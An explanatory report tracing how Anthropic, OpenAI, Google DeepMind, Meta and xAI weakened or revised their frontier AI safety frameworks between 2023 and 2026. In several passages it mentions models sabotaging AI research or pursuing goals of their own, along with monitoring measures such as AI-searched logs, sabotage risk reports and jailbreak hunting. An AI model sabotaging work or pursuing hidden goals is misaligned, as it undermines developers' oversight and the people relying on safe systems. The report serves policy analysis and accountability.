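# How frontier AI developers loosened their safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

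## What did developers promise in their first safety frameworks?

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models states which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks cover catastrophic harm, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other policies cover harms such as bias and misinformation.

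The idea of safety frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and METR surveys them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write some of them into law.

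Seven AI developers have revised the safety frameworks they wrote for themselves. In *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions and found that developers had weakened many more commitments than they had strengthened. How far the companies retreated depends on what they first promised and on what counts as weakening a promise.

### How an if-then commitment works

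The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold). Anthropic's first policy spelled out nearly every step of this process (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program was ASL-1, and Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before it trained any ASL-3 model.

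One danger that Anthropic's first framework covered was a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic would test models on a list of tasks that such a model would have to be able to do. A model that reached a 50% success rate across the list would need the ASL-3 safeguards, chiefly security for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Anthropic promised to protect the weights so well that criminals and other non-state hackers would be "unlikely to be able to steal" them, and even a government could do so only at significant expense.

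If a test came back positive and that security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training. If the security was not ready, the company would "pause training and analyze the level of risk". If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming. Training would stay paused until the safeguards existed if the model really was close to the danger threshold. If the model had already passed that threshold, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and its chief executive, head of security and others would meet to decide whether to delete them.

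These commitments work only if models are tested in time. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and also every three months. It aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the point where a model triggered the tests and the point where it became dangerous. With that margin, a model that fell just short of the trigger in one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. But the margin was only a goal, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

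Over these details stood a general pledge. Anthropic would "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of what it had done. It even promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. (It gave up the unilateral form of the pledge in 2026.)

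Anthropic also considered its rivals. It measured a model's danger against a baseline of search engines and textbooks, and expressly excluded other companies' language models from that baseline because it feared a "race to the bottom". It allowed one narrow exception, which would not have covered an ordinary commercial competitor. If, say, a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", but it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible.

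### The other first promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. Each model would get two grades per area, one without safeguards and one with them, and the limits on deployment and development applied to the second. "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", OpenAI wrote, and only those at "high" or below could be "developed further".

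A forecast alone was enough to trigger OpenAI's rule on halting training, at least on paper. In the company's example, staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model still in training will reach "critical" risk in cyberattack within six months. OpenAI then stops training that model until safeguards can hold the risk at "high".

OpenAI's bar for stopping training was higher than Anthropic's. Being able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" was one of the abilities that made a model "critical" under OpenAI's framework, whereas early signs of self-replication in the laboratory were enough for Anthropic's ASL-3. OpenAI's framework was also more flexible in other ways. Work that made a model safer could continue during a stop, and limiting a release to trusted parties might count as a safeguard. The company's leadership could make decisions without its safety advisory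 group, although the board could overrule the leadership.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. Its thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", are the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR first surveyed developers' frameworks that August. It reviewed three, including Google DeepMind's, and found that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment if the safeguards fell short.

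The Frontier AI Safety Commitments turned a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, agreeing to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and for containing those risks. Four more signed later. Twelve developers have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Seven published theirs within two weeks in February 2025, around the next summit, in Paris.

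Promising to publish a framework left developers largely free to decide what it contained. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release, eight had conditions for halting development, and three had no capability thresholds.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, was in the February group and made some of the firmest promises of any developer. It wrote that if a model reached the "critical" threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development", and that if a model reached "high", "we will not release the frontier AI externally". xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the Grok models, published a draft a week later, on 10 February. It relied on scores in standard tests more than most developers did, and committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards to find weaknesses.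 It promised less clearly to stop development. In December 2025, after xAI had revised the draft, METR counted it among the companies with conditions for halting a release, but not among those with conditions for halting development.

### What counts as loosening

Zhu sorts changes to a commitment by six features: scope, threshold, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure and consequence. Suppose a developer promises to have outside experts test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, publish the results, and withhold any model that would let a biology student make one. The developer narrows the scope if it tests only its largest models. It raises the threshold if it withholds a model only when someone with no training could make a weapon. It changes the actor if its own staff run the tests, and it reduces disclosure if it keeps the results private. It softens the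 consequence if it releases the model with extra filters instead of withholding it.

The last factor, strength, depends on the verb. Zhu ranks "must", "will", "commit to" and the plain present tense ("we test every model") as strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend".

A revision loosens a framework when it weakens a commitment in any of these six respects, removes it, or moves it to a document that binds the developer less. Renumbering a commitment or rewording it with the same force does not count. Zhu counts changes that tighten a commitment in one respect and relax it in another as weakening, which skews any tally somewhat towards loosening.

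Two kinds of change are hard to classify under the definition. The first is when a threshold becomes vaguer. Until September 2025, a model met Google DeepMind's threshold for speeding up AI research if progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company then removed the number and changed the comparison to "historical rates". This might be stricter in practice, because Google DeepMind can now act at a speed-up of 1.5x, and a smaller jump would qualify if "historical" includes slower years. But the text is looser however the company applies it, because outsiders can no longer show that the company has crossed its own threshold, and that makes the promise less binding.

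The sentence with the "2x" change also has another edit that loosens the threshold. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate research, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" that way. A model that could accelerate research but hasn't been used to do so therefore no longer counts. The "2x" change itself may be immaterial, since "2x" was arguably only an example and Zhu's rules treat changes to examples as immaterial if the underlying rule stands.

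Rules that move to another document are also hard to classify. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its plans for security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The nearest surviving text is in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document of the kind that developers now publish to meet legal duties. California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under its law, so the new document may well bind Anthropic more than the old one did, and the move alone is not loosening. But the wording also changed. Anthropic used to "expect" its audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample audits of its controls, and attacks by renowned experts. Now its controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is firmer but covers much less, so on balance this is a loosening of scope. Zhu groups all relocated rules with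 the weakened ones, including rules that became recommendations. Those that became recommendations are the clear cases of loosening, because the company no longer has to follow them.

### The main versions

Most of the dates below come from Zhu's collection of framework texts. The descriptions of Anthropic's revisions come mainly from its own version history (Anthropic, 2026). Two more entries come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and its compliance document (2026).

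| Date | Developer | Version | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Sep 2023 | Anthropic | 1.0 | First framework, with AI Safety Levels |
| 18 Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Beta | Four risk categories, four grades |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 1.0 | First version |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Anthropic | 2.0 | Testing interval set at six months |
| 3 Feb 2025 | Meta | 1.1 | First version in Zhu's collection |
| 4 Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | 2.0 | First revision |
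| 10 Feb 2025 | xAI | Draft | First draft; another on 20 February |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Anthropic | 2.1 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | 2 | Three tracked categories |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | 2.2 | ASL-3 security rule amended on insiders |
| 20 Aug 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework | First version not marked as a draft |
| 22 Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | 3.0 | Thresholds reworded |
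| 19 Dec 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Separate compliance document |
| 30 Dec 2025 | xAI | Frontier AI Framework | Revised under a new name |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | 3.0 | Full rewrite; Risk Reports introduced |
| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | 3.1 | AI research threshold clarified |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Meta | 2 | Revised as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
| 17 Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind | 3.1 | Revised, with an itemised list of changes |
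| 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | 3.2 | Oversight trust may request outside review |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 | Chemical and biological threshold revised |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Separate compliance document |
| 30 Jun 2026 | xAI | Frontier AI Framework | Risk acceptance criteria rewritten |
| 8 Jul 2026 | Anthropic | 3.4 | Automated research threshold revised |
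| 18 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | None yet | Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework announced |

Two other developers revised their frameworks in 2026, Microsoft in February and Naver, a South Korean internet company, in July. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had not revised theirs by the end of July 2026, when Zhu's collection ends.

OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company decided in August that the existing document, which dates mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI kept using the old framework in the meantime, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, applied it to rate a model "Critical" for the first time, in cybersecurity. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company set out early guidelines for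 the safety documentation that it thinks should precede further frontier training, and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

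## How did Anthropic's commitment to pause change between 2023 and 2026?

Anthropic withdrew its 2023 pledge to pause in two steps. In October 2024 it allowed itself to use temporary safeguards instead of pausing, and in February 2026 it dropped the commitment except in a few situations that depend on its competitors. Smaller revisions in between kept the commitment but made it less likely that the company would have to pause.

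The table shows what Anthropic said it would do if a model needed safeguards that were not ready. The first three quotations come from the texts Zhu collected.

| Version | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | For new models in training: "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" |
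| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards: "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0; in other cases, "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |

### Temporary safeguards instead of a pause

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would now reduce the risk by other means until they were. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that were "faster or simpler to implement", as long as they gave "the same level of assurance" as the full standard.

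Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model can help people make biological weapons, and its security team needs four more months to meet the ASL-3 standard. Under the 2023 policy, the company would have had to stop scaling for those four months. From October 2024, the chief executive and one other officer could approve a stopgap, such as letting fewer staff access the model's weights, and the company could keep using the model. Nobody is worse off if the stopgap is as good as the full standard, but the chief executive helps decide whether it is, and the company loses money during a pause.

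Anthropic also changed which findings would call for ASL-3, and explained the changes in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In 2023, the ability to self-replicate was a trigger for ASL-3. It later became a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on safeguards, but would not need to have them in place. The company had decided that self-replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. It added a different threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development.

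The rules on testing became looser too. Anthropic still required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but it lengthened the time-based interval from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often when they should have been improving their tests. Fewer but better tests may well be safer. Anthropic also disclosed that its latest round of tests had finished three days late, a delay that hardly matters.

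The loss of the sixfold safety margin is harder to dismiss, because the margin was meant to ensure that a pause came before a model was dangerous. Anthropic replaced it with "informal estimates" of how models would improve, saying that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. Anthropic did make one testing requirement stricter. It now had to make a positive case that a model was far from the thresholds, whereas before it only had to run a fixed set of tests and see whether the model passed them.

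### A lower bar for security

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It undertook instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so a rule about "the next level" added complexity for little benefit. That explanation is reasonable, but the new commitment had no deadline, unlike the old one. The same revision added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that May.

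Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and changed a single footnote, about insiders. Under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic must be able to keep certain kinds of thief away from its model weights. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that requirement, meaning roughly very capable employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Read literally, the old exclusion did not cover a skilled engineer who steals the weights to sell them to a criminal gang, but the new one does.

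Anthropic argued that theft by insiders adds little to the dangers ASL-3 is meant to address. It said a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons becomes likely when many people can use a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets any user past the safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For models that speed up AI research, the company's concern was sabotage by the models themselves. The argument about weapons holds only if the thief keeps the model's weights private, because posting them online would give everyone a model without safeguards.

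This revision affected when Anthropic would have to pause, though it did not mention pausing. The company had promised to stop training certain models until it met the ASL-3 security standard, and the revision made that standard easier to meet by requiring protection against fewer thieves.

### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, while *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens by calling it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

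In version 3.0 Anthropic also dropped the specific promises behind the old opening. In version 2.2 it had said it would monitor new models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If one was as capable as a model that required ASL-3 security, it would stop training until that security was in place. It had also written, "In the security context, we will delete model weights." On its face this was firmer than the 2023 text, which only required executives to meet to decide about deletion. In version 3.0 Anthropic no longer promises to delete weights, and its only remaining duty to delay is in an appendix about competitors.

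Version 3.0 also dropped the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a comprehensive assessment. The nearest replacement is a report every three to six months. Suppose that two weeks after publishing a report, Anthropic finishes a model with ten times the effective compute of any model the report covers. Under version 2.2, that increase alone would have required a comprehensive assessment. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis only if it releases the model and judges it "significantly more capable", or if it uses the model internally and judges that it poses significant new risks. Zhu points out that the announcement of version 3.0 gives the new schedule but doesn't say that the compute trigger was removed.

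Anthropic also removed the lower of version 2.2's two thresholds for automating AI research. A model would reach this threshold when it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a version of the higher one.

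Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day that it made this admission, and version 3.0 requires it to keep reporting on that risk. It must therefore still analyse the risk, but at this level of ability it no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Most of the old requirements for future models became advice to the whole industry. The core of version 3.0 is a table that lists dangerous abilities, what Anthropic plans to do about each one, and what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

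The row on AI that can automate AI research shows how far apart the two columns can be. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no one, including teams with the backing of "top-tier states", could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to take security at about level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, as well as controls that bind even the developer's own chief executive. For itself, Anthropic plans to:

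- run ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems
- assess its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended)
- get better at breaking its own safeguards
- publish reports with outside review

These are all activities, but the recommendation is about a result, and Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

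This matters most for the security of future models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund say the level-4 standard corresponds to what Anthropic used to call ASL-4 security. Anthropic had previously committed to reaching that standard, but now only recommends it.

Anthropic loosened its commitments on later, more dangerous models, but it kept its existing safeguards for current ones. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, it promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, a point Williams and Freund stress. Still, Zhu found that the rewrite materially changed 60 existing commitments. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them and strengthened four. It also added 26 new ones.

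### What the new instruments require

Many of those additions concern Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must cover all of its public models, any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and any other internal model it judges to pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. For each type of danger, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it believes it has crossed one of the recommended thresholds, and say whether it meets the safeguards it recommends to others. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and disclose where its practice has departed from the previous report.

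Anthropic discloses a lot, and Williams and Freund write that no other leading AI company explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. But no finding in a Risk Report obliges Anthropic to stop. It could report that the risk is high, argue that the benefits outweigh it, and release the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination".

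If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk (the claim that the model adds little to the danger from rivals' models), the report also needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust elects some of the company's directors.

Anthropic has only a loose obligation to maintain the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report. It must either keep to the description "or track and report noteworthy changes", usually in the next report, and it "should make a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from raising the risk significantly. For example, Anthropic can report in March that a filter protects its models, remove the filter in April, and disclose the removal in the summer.

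The second new instrument is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic must maintain it, publish at least a redacted version, and report whether it met its goals. The company chooses the goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It may change them at any time, though it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because it could not meet it.

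The first goals varied a lot in difficulty. One was to launch a set of "moonshot" research projects on security. Anthropic reported that it had done this by 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the Roadmap, and then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Another was to build a method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. This target was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, although the company set the target, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

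External review is meant to supply some of the missing independence. Under Version 3.0, reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. They see the whole Risk Report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential details. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

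But Anthropic must get a review only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. There is some logic to exempting lightly redacted reports, since outsiders can read the evidence for themselves. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said that none of its models yet required a review, although it was running pilots. METR reviewed part of a Risk Report later that year. Reviewers cannot block a release, and the policy does not say what Anthropic must do if they disagree with it.

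### How the threshold moved from version 3.1 to 3.4

The definition of "highly capable" now determines when outside review is required, and meeting it is also a condition for the remaining duties to delay. Anthropic has rewritten the definition twice since February.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall pace of AI progress or only the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic said it meant the overall pace. This is the higher bar, because if researchers work twice as fast but have no more computing power for their experiments, progress speeds up by less than a factor of two.

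Under version 3.4, of 8 July, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make that power three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold increase. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so the increase would have to be about 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

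The pace must also be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The second baseline excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose chips become scarce and progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but help from AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in the same year (3 × 3 = 9). Yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than before.

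Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may well continue without speeding up. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could account for half of all progress at Anthropic without outside review being required. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

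Anthropic also revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May. A model used to meet the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert support. It now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such a project needs, so that a well-funded team could do without one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world. This loosened the threshold, because substituting for an expert is harder than helping one. Anthropic tightened it in another respect, because the weapons now only have to threaten damage on the scale of COVID-19, rather than "far beyond" it.

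### Who sees the reports and who can ask for a review

The clearest tightening since February is in version 3.2, of 29 April, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. The Trust can now require an external review of all or part of any Risk Report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, where before it only had to consult the Trust, and the Trust receives regular briefings. These changes partly make up for the narrow conditions on compulsory review, since the Trust can request a review even if a model is not "highly capable". The public may not benefit much, because a review that the Trust requests can be private. The Trust has no general power to stop a model's release.

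Other edits changed what Anthropic must report and to whom. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report had to cover an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Zhu found that Anthropic changed this comparison in version 3.1 without mentioning it in either of its written summaries, although it did publish a marked-up copy of the text. In version 3.4, the comparison is with models in any earlier Risk Report. So once Anthropic has reported on one dangerous internal model, it need not report on a second, equally dangerous one unless it releases that model or uses it for large-scale autonomous research.

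Version 3.4 also let Anthropic show complete reports to fewer employees. All staff with regular clearance used to receive them. Now Anthropic must show them to at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share across a growing company. The revision also committed it to disclosing every redaction in the public version, at least in general terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section near the front on how the rules changed since the previous report.

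### Freedom to pause

Anthropic changed its wording on pausing only once after February. In version 3.1, it added that it might pause even where the policy did not require it to, and it acknowledged that this had also been true under version 3.0. In version 3.4, the wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. A company is always free to stop making its own product, so the sentence expresses Anthropic's attitude without committing it to anything.

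*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

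Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October edition of the Roadmap already included a plan for a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. The release pause resembles the deployment half of the 2023 pledge, but in 2023 Anthropic told the public in advance what would make it stop.

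### When did Anthropic give up the pause?

Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause is usually dated to February 2026, but Zhu finds that the pledge had already become much weaker by October 2024. Williams and Freund use the later date. They quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was the biggest change in that version.

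Zhu compared the 2023 pledge with the closest passage in version 2.0, on interim measures, and classed the difference as an unannounced weakening. But Anthropic wrote in its changelog for that version that it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

In 2024, Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were late, but it kept a narrower promise to stop training certain models until its security was ready. That promise appears in version 2.2 of its safety framework and probably dates from version 2.0, since Anthropic's notes on the versions between don't mention adding it. The 2024 change therefore weakened the commitment to pause without ending it. In 2026, Anthropic stopped committing to pause on its own, a change that Zhu also records and classes as announced.

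Before February 2026, Anthropic had to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, unless an exception applied. Since then, it has been free to continue without them unless special circumstances oblige it to stop. Williams and Freund note that the earlier policy had always contained an exception for reckless competitors, which Anthropic widened in 2024, and they conclude that all its commitments were conditional in principle. They also say that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

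## What did OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI loosen in their rules for testing and release?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI replaced many of their fixed rules on testing and release with their own judgement. OpenAI, for example, used to require a certain score before it released a model, and now decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Some of the old rules were badly designed. All four companies also tightened other commitments, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more of their existing commitments than they weakened.

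The table shows some of the main changes. The quotations for Meta and xAI come from the texts that Zhu collected.

| Company and date of change | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
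| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Approval by bodies "such as" three named councils | Approval by "the appropriate governance function" |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
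| xAI, June 2026 | "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | "a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk" |

### How OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release

In April 2025 OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" grades from its Preparedness Framework and kept "High" and "Critical". It said the two lower grades were "not operationally involved" in its work. But under the 2023 beta, OpenAI could release a model only if it was graded "medium" or lower with safeguards on. For biological weapons, a model was "medium" if it could help existing experts and "high" if it could also help people with basic training in the field.

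In version 2, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause such harm, matches each one to a safeguard and gives evidence of how well the safeguards work. The safety advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision.

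OpenAI had a good reason to stop grading models with their safeguards on. It called its old method of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge but still have that knowledge, and a user with a jailbreak can get at it. Studying each safeguard separately should reveal more, but outsiders have less to check. They used to be able to compare a score with the published definition of "medium", but OpenAI now sets no pass marks and gives only examples of what might show that a risk is "sufficiently" low, such as how quickly it can fix a new jailbreak.

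### Which models make OpenAI stop development

If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must still "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them is not enough to resume work, because OpenAI also requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI still requires extra safeguards when a model is forecast to become Critical, but it dropped the beta's example in which such a forecast stopped a training run.

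OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical. In the beta, a model was "critical" if it could enable anyone to make a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In version 2, a model is Critical for biological and chemical weapons only if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering work without human intervention. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that could guide a layperson through making a known pathogen, but under version 2 that model needs only High safeguards. This follows from OpenAI's new definition of Critical as a "qualitatively new threat vector", since a known weapon is not new.

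OpenAI also raised its "critical" threshold for AI research. The beta's example of a critical model was one that could find and confirm, on its own, a way to train models with half the computing power. Version 2 requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or the ability to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A generation that used to take 20 weeks would have to take four. OpenAI calls this speed-up a "lagging indicator" because the company might already have trained several more generations by the time it could confirm it. It therefore pairs the speed-up with the superhuman agent test, which has no numerical threshold.

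OpenAI lowered its threshold for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, which made its strictest rule easier to trigger. Originally, a Critical model had to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which hardly any model could ever do. Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had no Critical models at the time, but in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it gave a model that rating for the first time, for its abilities in cybersecurity.

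### OpenAI's rules on testing

OpenAI's beta framework called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase. Version 2 has no compute trigger. OpenAI tests models before deployment, and during development only if its forecasts suggest a model could pose a severe risk before release.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), better reasoning lets the company improve its models often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated tests that can keep pace. This is a fair objection to timing tests by compute, which would miss improvements from other sources, but it doesn't justify ending tests during large training runs. If OpenAI underestimates a model's capabilities, it may not test the model until training is over.

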